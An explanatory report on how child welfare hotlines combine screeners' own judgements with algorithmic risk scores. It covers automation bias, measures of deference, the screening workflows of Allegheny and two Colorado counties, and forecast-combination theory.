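# Human judgement before the algorithm: initial ratings, override rights and deference in algorithmic screening

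## Screening with a risk score: the terms and the measures of deference

Screening means deciding which of many incoming cases get closer attention. Courts, employers, police forces and child abuse and neglect hotlines all do it. US child welfare agencies received 4.365 million reports of abuse and neglect, which they call referrals, in federal fiscal year 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the annual federal statistics. The agencies screened in 47.1 per cent of these referrals, which means they sent them for investigation. Screening out a referral means closing it without an investigation.

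Some agencies give hotline staff a risk score for each referral, a number from a statistical model that ranks the case by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. Staff gain nothing from the score if they ignore it, and following it does harm when it is wrong. A few agencies try to manage both problems by having staff judge the case before they see the score and then limiting when they can depart from the tool's default. Whether that helps depends largely on deference, which here means moving one's decision towards the tool's output.

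### One referral, from call to decision

Suppose a teacher calls a county hotline about a seven-year-old boy. He has come to school hungry and in the same dirty clothes all week, and he told her that his mother does not get up in the mornings. The teacher has seen no injuries. The call worker searches the county's records and finds a neglect referral about the boy's older sister, closed four years ago, and a short jail stay for the mother. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes such a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the records behind a referral run to hundreds of data elements. The practical argument for a score is that workers find it hard to use that much material systematically in every case.

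The county's tool turns the records into a score of 18 out of 20. In Allegheny's version of such a tool, each point covers a twentieth of the ranking, so an 18 places a child above roughly 85 per cent of the children ranked and does not mean a 90 per cent chance of harm. The Allegheny models estimated the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home or reported again, which are narrower outcomes than harm. The model uses only administrative records, so the score doesn't take into account what the teacher said about this week.

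The worker now has to screen the referral in or out. If she screens it in and nothing is wrong, an investigator will have intruded on a family and spent hours that another child needed. If she screens it out and the boy is in danger, he could die. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats that harm as beyond comparison with the harm of a needless investigation. The worker knows things the model does not use, and the model uses the records more consistently than she can. Neither can replace the other, so the agency has to decide how to combine them.

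### Order, default and override

Part of that decision is when the worker sees the score of 18. In a human-first design, she sees it only after recording or stating her own judgement. In a tool-first design, it is on her screen when she opens the file, and she reads everything else with it in mind.

The agency also has to decide what happens if nobody intervenes. It can treat the score as information only, so that nothing follows until the worker decides. Or it can attach a default to some scores, for instance by sending any referral that scores 18 or above to an investigator unless someone stops it. If it sets a default, it also has to decide who may override it, that is, make a decision that departs from it. The worker might be able to do so on her own authority, or might have to write down a reason or persuade a supervisor.

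An agency can combine these choices freely, and one may protect the worker's judgement while another restricts it. One county might ask for the worker's view before showing her the score, then require a supervisor's signature to close a case that scores 18. Another might show her the score at once and leave the decision entirely to her. If staff in both counties screen in most of the high-scoring referrals, their reasons may be quite different. In the first county, a worker may still think the boy's case should be closed but screen it in to avoid an argument with her supervisor.

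### Deference, bias and error

Deference can be right or wrong. If the worker goes back to the sister's old file because of the score of 18 and finds a detail that changes her mind, she has deferred to the tool and done her job well. Researchers use separate terms for the ways deference, or the lack of it, goes wrong.

Automation bias is the habit of giving an automated output too much weight. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its definition from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The habit leads to two kinds of error. A worker makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, such as by screening in a family whose score is high only because a clerk attached a stranger's criminal record to the file. She makes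 an error of omission when she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as by letting a case go because the score is 3, even though the caller described a burn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term the same way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and note that both errors occurred in aviation and monitoring work well before modern AI.

Both also appear in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment with software that warns of errors in prescriptions. Participants acted on false warnings, and when the software failed to flag a real error, they missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people who had no software. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. The benefit and the harm came from the same willingness to follow the software, so any attempt to reduce that willingness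 has to account for the lost benefit.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms describe outcomes in particular cases, whereas automation bias is a tendency that can cause over-reliance. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which De-Arteaga and colleagues define as ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. They point out that research on the two tendencies has mostly looked at different kinds of task. Most work on automation bias concerns diagnosis, in cockpits and clinics, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Most work on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster makes some mistakes and users therefore have grounds to distrust any tool. A hotline score is a forecast, so findings from cockpits may not carry over to it.

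Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number seen earlier. Unlike deference, it does not require the person to regard the number as advice. A worker who sees the 18 first may estimate higher than she otherwise would have, even if she has resolved to disregard it. Her own first number can also anchor her later estimates once she has written it down.

### Why a high rate of following proves little

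Suppose a tool is right on 200 of 300 referrals, and a worker follows it on 200 of the 300. If her 100 overrides all fall on the tool's mistakes, she gets every referral right. If they all fall on referrals where the tool was right, she gets only 100 right. A following rate of two-thirds is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 33 to 100 per cent. The example is adapted from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). Following the tool more often narrows the range at both ends. A worker who follows it on 270 referrals has only 30 overrides, so she gets between 170 and 230 right.

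According to *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), when a person should follow a tool depends on the tool's mistakes. If the mistakes are random, nobody can pick them out, so the best policy is to follow the tool every time if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only if the mistakes have some pattern that a person can detect. There is reason to expect such a pattern on a hotline, because the worker hears the call and the model does not.

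In child protection, the score estimates one kind of risk, but the decision also depends on the allegation itself, any recent investigation of the family and the resources available. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that agencies do not expect workers to follow every score. A worker can trust the tool's estimate completely and still have a good reason to decide the other way.

### The weight on advice

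The standard measure of how far a person moves towards advice is the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose the worker first rates the boy's risk at 8 on the tool's scale. The tool gives 18, and she settles on 12. She has moved 4 of the 10 points between her first rating and the tool's score, so her weight on advice is 0.4.

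*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) explains that a weight of 0 means she did not move and a weight of 1 means she adopted the tool's number outright. Values outside that range can occur. If she had gone down to 6, away from the advice, the weight would be −0.2; if she had overshot to 20, it would be 1.2. The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If she starts at 17 and the tool gives 18, a final answer of 19 yields a weight of 2 and a final answer of 16 yields −1, although she has barely changed her mind. If she starts at 18, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

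How analysts handle these cases can change the result a lot. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people forecast figures for municipal tasks, with advice labelled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. One summary dropped the rounds in which the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart, trimmed the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1, and averaged them by person. This gave weights of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively. Another summary fitted a single weight to all the rounds, which makes wide gaps count far more, and gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The company's system went from the lowest weight to the highest with no change in anybody's behaviour, so a published weight on advice is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

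Nor is there a correct value that holds everywhere. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a person who combines a prior estimate with one piece of advice gives the advice a weight of

$$w = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

where $r$ is how precise the person believes the advice to be, relative to the prior estimate. A weight of 0.4 corresponds to an $r$ of two-thirds: the worker behaves as if the tool were two-thirds as precise as her own reading of the case. If it is really twice as precise, and its errors are independent of hers, she should have given it a weight of 0.67 and she moved too little. If it is only half as precise she should have given it 0.33, and she moved slightly too far.

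### Four outcomes when person and tool disagree

Screening decisions are yes or no, so researchers count how often people switch their answers rather than measuring how far an answer moves towards the advice. Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. If the first answer and the advice differ, one of them is right, and the person either switches to the advice or keeps the first answer.

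| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. The first is how often people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both.

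Suppose the worker handles 200 referrals in a month and her first answer matches the tool's on 140 of them. Of the other 60, the tool is right on 40 and she is right on 20. She switches to the tool's answer on 24 of the 40 and keeps her own on 12 of the 20, so both ratios are 0.6. She ends up right on 36 of the disputed referrals, compared with 20 for her first answers, so the tool has helped her even though she over-relied on it in 8 cases. But she would have been right on 40 if she had always followed it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if person and tool together do better than either would alone, and she falls short by that test.

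### Agreement is not deference

By the end of the month this worker's final decisions match the tool's on 172 of 200 referrals, or 86 per cent. She had reached the same answer on 140 of those before she saw the tool's recommendation. She switched to the tool's answer on the other 32, which is 16 per cent of her caseload and a little over half of the 60 cases where her initial answer differed from the tool's. An auditor who saw only her final decisions might wrongly conclude that she does whatever the tool recommends.

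The same thing happens with numerical estimates. A final answer close to the model's may mean that the person moved a long way or that she started nearby, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses the weight on advice for this reason. If two workers both finish at 17 when the tool gives 18, the one who began at 6 has a weight of 0.92 and the one who began at 17 has a weight of 0.

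Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer already matches the advice, because the final decision can't show whether the advice had any influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the four outcomes above, while ten used an older convention that looks only at the advice and the final answer. That convention counts a person as over-relying if they were wrong from the start and received the same wrong answer as advice, even though the advice changed nothing. Two papers that report rates of over-reliance can therefore be counting different events.

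All of these measures of movement depend on a first judgement made before the person sees the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected one. Researchers can also use it to work out how well the best possible combination of the person's judgement and the tool's would have performed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this benchmark. Most agencies have no record of first judgements, because workers normally record only their final decisions. A human-first design creates this record during ordinary work, provided that workers cannot change their entries once the score appears. The agency can then check how much its staff defer, whether or not the design improves their decisions.

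An agency can count switches from its own records, but to sort them into the four outcomes it has to know which answer was right. When a worker screens out a referral, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. The first judgement may also not stay independent of the score. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose invented patients before and after seeing an AI system's advice, and noted that repeated exposure could affect the answers people gave before the advice arrived. A worker who has seen several thousand scores can probably guess that the boy's will be high. If she raises her first rating because of that guess, her deference will be recorded as agreement.

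## How child protection agencies order the rating, the score and the override

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, record their first judgement of each referral as a pair of ratings before they see its score. This is close to a human-first design, but staff make the decision later. The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado adopted similar tools for use in team meetings, and chose different moments to introduce the score.

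### Allegheny County: two ratings, then the score

Pennsylvania law gives screeners no choice about whether to investigate some referrals. State staff put each report into one of two legal classes. A child protective services (CPS) referral alleges abuse or severe neglect, and the county must investigate it. A general protective services (GPS) referral mostly alleges less serious neglect, and the county may close it. In 2017, 11,751 of the county's 15,768 referrals were GPS, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The tool scores both classes, but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that staff use the score only for GPS decisions.

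A flow chart in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, shows the order of work. The screener takes down the report, gathers more information from the caller and other sources, and looks up the people involved in the county's linked records. She then rates the level of risk and the severity of the safety threat to the child, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the two ratings are multiplied to give a single figure from 1 to 9. Next she runs the tool, and then she consults her supervisor, who makes the decision. In a few cases a worker visits the home first, which the county calls a field screen.

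On paper, the ratings come before the score. In a 2024 review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also says that screeners generate a score once the referral has complete data on "clients, risk, safety and allegations". But the flow chart does not show whether the software blocks the tool until both ratings are in, or whether a screener may go back and change them. The county's list of frequently asked questions says that staff must generate a score before they finalise a decision and that screeners cannot alter it, but it gives no such rules for the ratings.

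If a screener can still change her ratings after seeing a high-risk notice, she could raise them to match, and the record would show agreement where she had deferred to the tool. Screeners can also run the tool more than once. According to the county's 2024 review, some reran it with slightly different data to work out how it calculates scores, so they had already seen a score before the second run.

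A screener's rating would not be a first decision even if nobody could edit it. A screener who rates a referral 4 has not said whether she would close it, so if the referral later goes to an investigator, an analyst cannot count this as a change of decision. The flow chart also has no step where the supervisor, who makes the decision, records a view before seeing the score. Rating first protects the screener's judgement from the score's influence, but the supervisor may read the ratings and the score together.

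A long gap between staff judgement and the score has also caused problems in the county. In late 2017 the hotline was short-staffed and calls were rising, so screeners began sorting referrals into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious, using only the information in the report. They sometimes ran the tool on the last group a week or two later, and some of those referrals turned out to be high risk. Managers had no monitoring that would have caught this, and the county says it was lucky to notice. It added support for the hotline and now tracks how long each referral waits for a score.

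### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

The tool calculates a score for every child in the home and shows only the highest. In Version 1, which ran until November 2018, that score could come from either of two models, one predicting placement outside the home and the other a new referral. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that Version 2 dropped the re-referral model because a child could score high on it when people kept calling about the same issue during a custody dispute. Since that change, the score has ranked children only by the predicted chance that a court will order their removal from home within two years.

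The screener sees the highest score in the household, so a household with four children has four chances to reach 18. High scores are therefore more common among referrals than among individual records. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 per cent of the individual records that the developers used to set the scale, but the high-risk protocol of Version 2 covered 24 per cent of referrals.

The county attaches defaults to the two ends of the scale, and has changed the rules over time.

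| | Version 1, 2016 to 2018 | Version 2, from late 2018 | As described in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to screen in | Placement score of 18 or more | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 |
| Default to screen out | None | Score of 1 to 10 and every child 12 or over | Score of 1 to 12 and every child 7 or over |

The high-risk rule has barely changed, but the low-risk rule now covers a much wider range of cases. Under the 2018 rules, a screener handling a family with a score of 11 and one child, aged eight, would have seen the score but had no default decision. Under the rules described in 2024, the form defaults to screen-out for that family. The rules do not appear to have changed since. Rittenhouse and colleagues still give 1 to 12 and 18 to 20 as the score bands of the latest protocols in 2026, and the Allegheny County Department of Human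 Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, mentions no new thresholds.

When a protocol applies, the screener sees its name but not the score. A high-risk notice means the score is 18, 19 or 20. A low-risk notice covers a wider range and is the same for a 1 as for a 12. For every other referral, she sees the score itself, even if it is low. For example, a family that scores 5 but has a four-year-old doesn't qualify for the low-risk protocol, so she sees the 5 and the decision has no default.

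### Who may override, and who never sees the score

Supervisors may override either default. To close a high-risk referral, a supervisor must explicitly approve the closure and justify it in writing. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the low-risk default as a recommendation to screen out, and say that staff can screen such a referral in without a supervisor's approval. According to the county, the form is preset to screen-out, so somebody must at least change the selection. The two descriptions are compatible, and under both it is harder to close a high-risk referral than to investigate a low-risk one.

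The name of Version 1's top category, "mandatory screen-in", was misleading because supervisors could override it from the start and did so for more than a third of the children in that category. The county calls the defaults nudges in its FAQ and says it chose them out of concern that the score would have too much power. That reasoning works if the alternative was a binding rule, but a default gives the tool more power than a score provided purely as information, because a supervisor who does nothing has followed the default.

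For referrals outside the protocols, screeners and supervisors have the score and can use full discretion. Some referrals have no score because the tool does not run when the county holds nothing on the people involved beyond details such as age and address. In April 2017, this applied to about one referral in ten.

Once the county decides to investigate, the score is not shown to the investigator, later caseworkers or the courts. According to the county's 2024 review, the purpose is to keep the score out of findings of maltreatment and decisions to open a case or remove a child. Another reason to withhold it is that the model predicts removal. If investigators knew that a family had scored 20 and were quicker to seek removal because of it, the score would help cause the outcome it predicted, and the model would look more accurate than it was. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners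 work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the two groups have little chance to talk.

In 2019 the county considered changing this rule by showing scores to the manager who sets response times, or to supervisors of investigations, because too many high-risk cases were still going without services. It weighed the possible benefit against the danger of "reinforcing our own system behavior". Its review five years later still described investigators as working without the score.

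### Two Colorado counties: a team and a later reveal

Colorado has required group decisions on referrals in all 64 counties since 2015, according to *A Guide to RED Team in Colorado*. A RED (Review, Evaluate and Direct) Team is a meeting where child welfare staff decide together which referrals to investigate. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how a suburban county south of Denver added a score to these meetings. Each morning, at least one supervisor and two caseworkers review the previous day's referrals. They use a set of questions about risk and safety, and they can consult state child welfare records and court records during the meeting.

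The Douglas tool also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of removal within two years. The score is available only the next day, because the state system matches new referrals to old records overnight. Staff who must send someone out at once therefore decide without it.

For the rest, the county had to choose whether to reveal the score before the team discussed a referral or at the end. Showing it first might save time and reduce confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for a view one already holds. A team that had taken the family's side early on might read the old files more critically if it knew the score was 19. Showing it last might make people think harder about the case. Some worried that a team that saw a high score first would screen the referral in without further thought.

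Both arguments are about people settling on an answer too soon, but they differ over whether the caller's story or the score is more likely to cause it. The county tried both orders in a four-week trial. Teams saw the score before discussion in the first part and after making a preliminary decision in the second. The county then chose to show the score later. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a focus group and other staff feedback from the trial but do not compare the decisions teams made under each order, so the county's choice is weak evidence that showing the score later works better.

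Douglas set no default. The team may screen out a referral that scores 20 or screen in one that scores 1, and staff learned in training that the tool would not dictate a response. But the county planned for its intake manager and an administrator to review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to close. Low-scoring referrals that a team wanted to investigate would be reviewed only periodically, after the fact. A team that closes a high-scoring case can therefore expect someone senior to read it, so the score works partly as a default.

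The one exception is for referrals about young people in crisis. These skip the team and go to a supervisor, who receives the score directly and is not required to make a preliminary decision.

Investigators in Douglas don't see the score either, although staff debated this at length. An investigator who doesn't know about a high score may not understand why she has been sent to look into a mild allegation, and may miss the chance to offer the family help. The county decided that the risk of the score influencing her clinical judgement mattered more. It also tries not to assign a case to anyone who was on the team that discussed it. Allegheny has less need for this precaution because its offices are separate.

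Larimer County, a larger Colorado county that has run a randomised trial of a similar tool, reportedly introduced the score earlier, when someone read it out after the team had heard the allegation but before deliberation began. Team members might have formed private views by then, but nobody had argued for one. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a tool-first design, because the group forms its judgement already knowing the score. As in Douglas, the score was for information only.

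### Severity now and removal later

Allegheny's severity rating concerns the threat to the child in the current report. The score predicts whether a court will order the child's removal within the next two years, and most of its inputs are historical. In Douglas, 373 of the model's 460 predictors describe the family's past contact with child welfare or its use of public benefits. Only 26 describe the current referral, such as how many victims and other adults it names, and none of these describes what the caller says happened.

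Allegheny's first model also left out the allegation, and trainers told staff that the score did not reflect it. The county had thought screeners were better placed to judge the allegation themselves. Screeners asked for it to be included, and the county added allegations to the predictors in Version 2 because this raised screeners' confidence in the score. A report of neglect can now affect a family's score, but a database field records little of what a teacher describes over the phone.

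The rating and the score measure different things, so they can conflict without either being wrong. Alex Jutca, who leads analytics for the county, gave two examples in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*. A family with nothing worrying in its records may be the subject of one terrible allegation, and a screener should send that case for investigation despite the low score. A teenager heading for trouble with the juvenile courts may have a high score although nobody at home is mistreating him, and a screener might reasonably close that case.

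The county believes supervisors override the high-risk protocol partly because many of the children are older, with long histories and allegations that don't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. Hospital data show that these children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The county concluded that it might need to offer them help outside the child protection system. In such cases, the supervisor may have been right that an investigation was the wrong response, even though the score was right about the risk.

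Caseworkers themselves give similar reasons. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found that caseworkers attributed differences between their decisions and the scores to the algorithm's emphasis on history and its lack of context.

A high score is also a weaker prediction than it may sound. When the developers applied Version 1 to past referrals, about 22 per cent of those in the top category led to a placement outside the home within two years, compared with about 2 per cent in the lowest. That roughly twelvefold difference is a good reason to look closely at high-scoring referrals, but nearly four in five of those in the top category did not lead to a placement in that time.

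This makes Allegheny's multiplied rating hard to compare with the score. A screener who rates risk 3 and severity 1 gets a product of 3, and so does a colleague who rates risk 1 and severity 3. If the tool returns a 19, the first screener broadly agrees with it about risk and thinks the present incident is minor, while the second disagrees with it about risk and is alarmed by the incident. An analyst who had only the products could not tell the two apart. The separate ratings are more useful, and the risk rating is the more natural one to compare with the score.

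Some disagreements are mistakes. A screener may give a low risk rating because she overlooked a sibling's file, and the tool exists partly to catch that. The useful test is whether her reason rests on something the model does not use, such as the grandmother having moved in last week. A claim that the family has no real history fails this test if the records show one.

### One referral under each workflow

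In Allegheny, the report about the hungry seven-year-old is a GPS referral, because the teacher describes neglect and has seen no injuries. After reading the family's records, the screener rates the risk 2 and the severity 1, for a product of 2, and runs the tool. The boy scores 18 and his eleven-year-old sister scores 15, but the screener doesn't see either score. Because the higher score is 18 and there is a child under 16 in the home, her screen shows the high-risk protocol and the form is already set to screen in.

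She tells her supervisor that she thinks the school can handle this. If he agrees, he has to override the default and write down why, perhaps that an aunt has started coming in each morning and the school has arranged breakfast. If he isn't sure, he can let the default stand. The investigator who then visits knows what the teacher said and what is in the files, but doesn't know that the family met the high-risk protocol. State law gives her 60 days to finish the investigation.

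In Douglas, the team takes up the referral the next morning. The mother's jail stay may come up if the team looks at court records, but it would not feed directly into the score, because the Douglas model does not use jail data. Suppose the boy still scores 18. The team discusses the teacher's account and the sister's file and decides to screen out the referral. That decision would normally stand, because the county requires a second supervisor to check it only for children under six. Someone then opens the score. The team can change its decision or keep it. If the team keeps it, the intake manager or administrator should review the case.

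In Douglas, the team sees the score at the end of its discussion but before it records a decision. Nobody has to write down what the team decided before seeing the score, so if a score of 18 persuades the team to investigate, the file may show only a screen-in. Allegheny's procedure produces a written rating but no first decision.

In Larimer, the team would hear the teacher's account and then the score of 18. The discussion could easily start from the score, with one person asking what in the family's past explains it and another finding the sister's file. The team might reach the same decision as the Douglas team, for better or worse reasons. But it would have made no group decision before hearing the score, so even a recording of the meeting could not show whether the score had changed the team's mind.

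### What the 2026 federal brief says about discretion

In March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees child welfare programmes, published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief that encourages states to adopt tools of this kind. Its key points describe predictive models as a way to "support child welfare staff", which implies that people still make the decisions. They include no rule on when staff should see a score, whether a score should carry a default or who may override one. They mention human judgement mainly as a source of error, criticising manual risk assessments as "prone to human error and influence".

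After the brief, ACF offered state agencies $6 million to pilot predictive analytics, as Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports. The uses listed in ACF's grant announcement include training in responsible use and creating governance and quality assurance processes. An agency could use the money to write rules like Allegheny's.

The brief also recommends uses that Allegheny and Douglas decided against. It lists supervisors' oversight of active abuse and neglect investigations among the areas where predictive models do or could help. If a supervisor knows a family's score while directing an investigation, the score can influence the investigator even if the supervisor never shares it.

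## Why the order of judgement and the right to override should matter in theory

Allegheny's screeners rate a referral, and Douglas's teams discuss it, before they look at the score. The theoretical case for this order comes from research on combining forecasts. Averaging two estimates cancels some of their errors when the errors differ. A worker who has already seen the score is more likely to share the tool's mistakes, so her judgement adds less to the score.

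### The best weight on the tool

Suppose a worker and a tool both estimate a child's risk on the same scale, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let $s$ be the typical size of the worker's error (its standard deviation), $t$ the typical size of the tool's, and $r$ the correlation between the two errors. If the final estimate gives the tool a weight of $w$ and the worker the rest, the variance of its error is

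$$V = w^2t^2 + (1-w)^2s^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s\,t$$

Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 which weight makes this smallest, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field. The derivation in *Combination of Forecasts* sets the slope of $V$ with respect to $w$ to zero and solves for the weight. Putting that weight back into the first formula gives the lowest variance the pair can reach:

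$$w^* = \frac{s^2 - rst}{s^2 + t^2 - 2rst} \qquad\qquad V^* = \frac{s^2t^2(1-r^2)}{s^2 + t^2 - 2rst}$$

If the worker's typical error is 4 points and the tool's is 3, the error variance is 16 when the worker rates alone and 9 when the tool does.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the tool | Variance at the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 5.76 | 6.25 |
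| 0.3 | 0.70 | 7.36 | 8.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 8.69 | 9.85 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.75 |

If the worker's errors are independent of the tool's, she improves its estimate a great deal even though she is less accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, she barely improves it, and at 0.75 she adds nothing. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give the general cut-off in *The forecast combination puzzle*, which is the smaller error divided by the larger. Above that cut-off, the formula gives the worker a negative weight, so the best estimate moves away from hers.

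No agency knows these three quantities exactly. Claeskens and colleagues prove that estimating the weights from data adds error, so a supposedly optimal combination can do worse than a simple average or one of the original estimates. In the table, a simple average easily beats the tool when the errors are independent but does worse than the tool when their correlation is 0.6. Independence therefore matters even more to an agency that must combine the two by rule of thumb.

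The correlation between human and algorithmic errors is especially hard to measure. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.23 between people's own yes-or-no judgements and an AI system's recommendations, but that measures how often their answers agree, not their errors. To correlate errors, an agency has to know the right answers, and it usually doesn't know them for referrals it screens out.

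### What an early score can cost

A worker who moves towards the score does not necessarily destroy the information in her own view. Suppose she sees the score first and reports the midpoint between it and her own view. The error in her reported figure now has a correlation of 0.6 with the tool's error, but its variance has dropped from 16 to 6.25, because half of the figure is the tool's estimate. Anyone who knows that she went exactly halfway can recover her own view and combine it with the score, still reaching an error variance of 5.76. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a modelling specification for organisations that mix people and AI agents, includes a related calculation in which an apparent gain from seeing advice is really a reweighting of private evidence.

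The figure of 8.69 applies when the correlation rises and the worker's own error stays at 4. That could happen if the score changes what she looks at. After seeing a score of 18, she might spend ten minutes on the sister's old file, which the tool has already used, instead of asking the teacher who collects the boy from school. She would learn just as much, but more of it would overlap with what the tool has. Nobody could later recover what the teacher would have told her. In practice, nobody can work back to her own view either, because nobody knows how far she moved towards the score.

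The screener can also learn from an early score, for example by checking a record she would otherwise have missed. If her errors and the tool's have a correlation of 0.6, her typical error would have to fall from 4 to 2.5 for the tool-first order to match the mean squared error of 5.76 from combining two independent estimates. That is a large improvement, but perhaps a realistic one for a new screener facing hundreds of data elements.

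### People who have answered tend to discount advice

The independence argument assumes that someone then combines the two estimates sensibly. In a human-first design this is often the worker herself, and there is a lot of evidence that people do it badly. Much of it comes from the judge-advisor set-up, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. In this set-up one person, the judge, usually answers both before and after receiving advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term egocentric discounting for the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

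Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much people discount advice. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw an earlier student's estimate for each and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, yet the students gave their advice an average weight of 0.27. The best weights, which Yaniv calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the others 0.33. In a further experiment, the more knowledgeable participants also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first answer. If experienced screeners do the same, they will discount the score most when it disagrees with them most, which is when it could change their decisions.

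Even so, the advice cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it the extra weight would have helped by only a few per cent more. Discounting the advice did little harm there because judge and adviser were about equally good, but it does more when the tool is better. In the example with errors of 4 and 3, a worker whose errors are independent of the tool's but who gives the tool a weight of only 0.27 has a variance of 9.18. That is worse than the tool alone and the 8.69 that an ideal weighting achieves at a correlation of 0.6. She needs a weight of about 0.30 to match the 8.69, and a weight of 0.40 lowers her variance to 7.2. Human-first can therefore lose its whole advantage if people stick too closely to their first answers.

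It isn't clear that answering first causes the discounting. Yaniv's students all answered first, so there was no other group to compare them with. Yaniv attributes the discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. He doubts that commitment to the first answer explains it, because his students answered privately and did not have to justify themselves or save face. A screener whose supervisor can read her ratings has reasons to appear consistent, so commitment could add to the discounting at a hotline. Discounting may also be a sensible habit that people bring into the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends it because trusting others too much can be very harmful in ordinary life.

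One way to keep people's independent judgements without relying on them to revise their own answers is to have a second person settle disagreements with the algorithm. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. When people's own answers differed from the AI system's, they accepted its advice in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 per cent of those where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues then simulated having a second person, who had not seen the advice, break the tie. These tie-breakers sided with the system in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right and against it in 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about 4.5 percentage points.

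The gain came mostly from following the system more often. The system disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. By these averages, the tie-breakers were also right in about 21 of the 34, the same as if they had followed the system every time. They also had to look at between 22 and 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. In Allegheny the supervisor could act as the tie-breaker, but only by forming a view before seeing either the ratings or the score.

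### When deference is rational

If the tool is better than the worker, moving towards it is usually right. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this objection to an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the test, they flipped some of the model's predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58 per cent, and treated following the wrong predictions as anchoring bias. Collins argues that participants were using the information they had, and that in most such tasks people move too little towards the algorithm.

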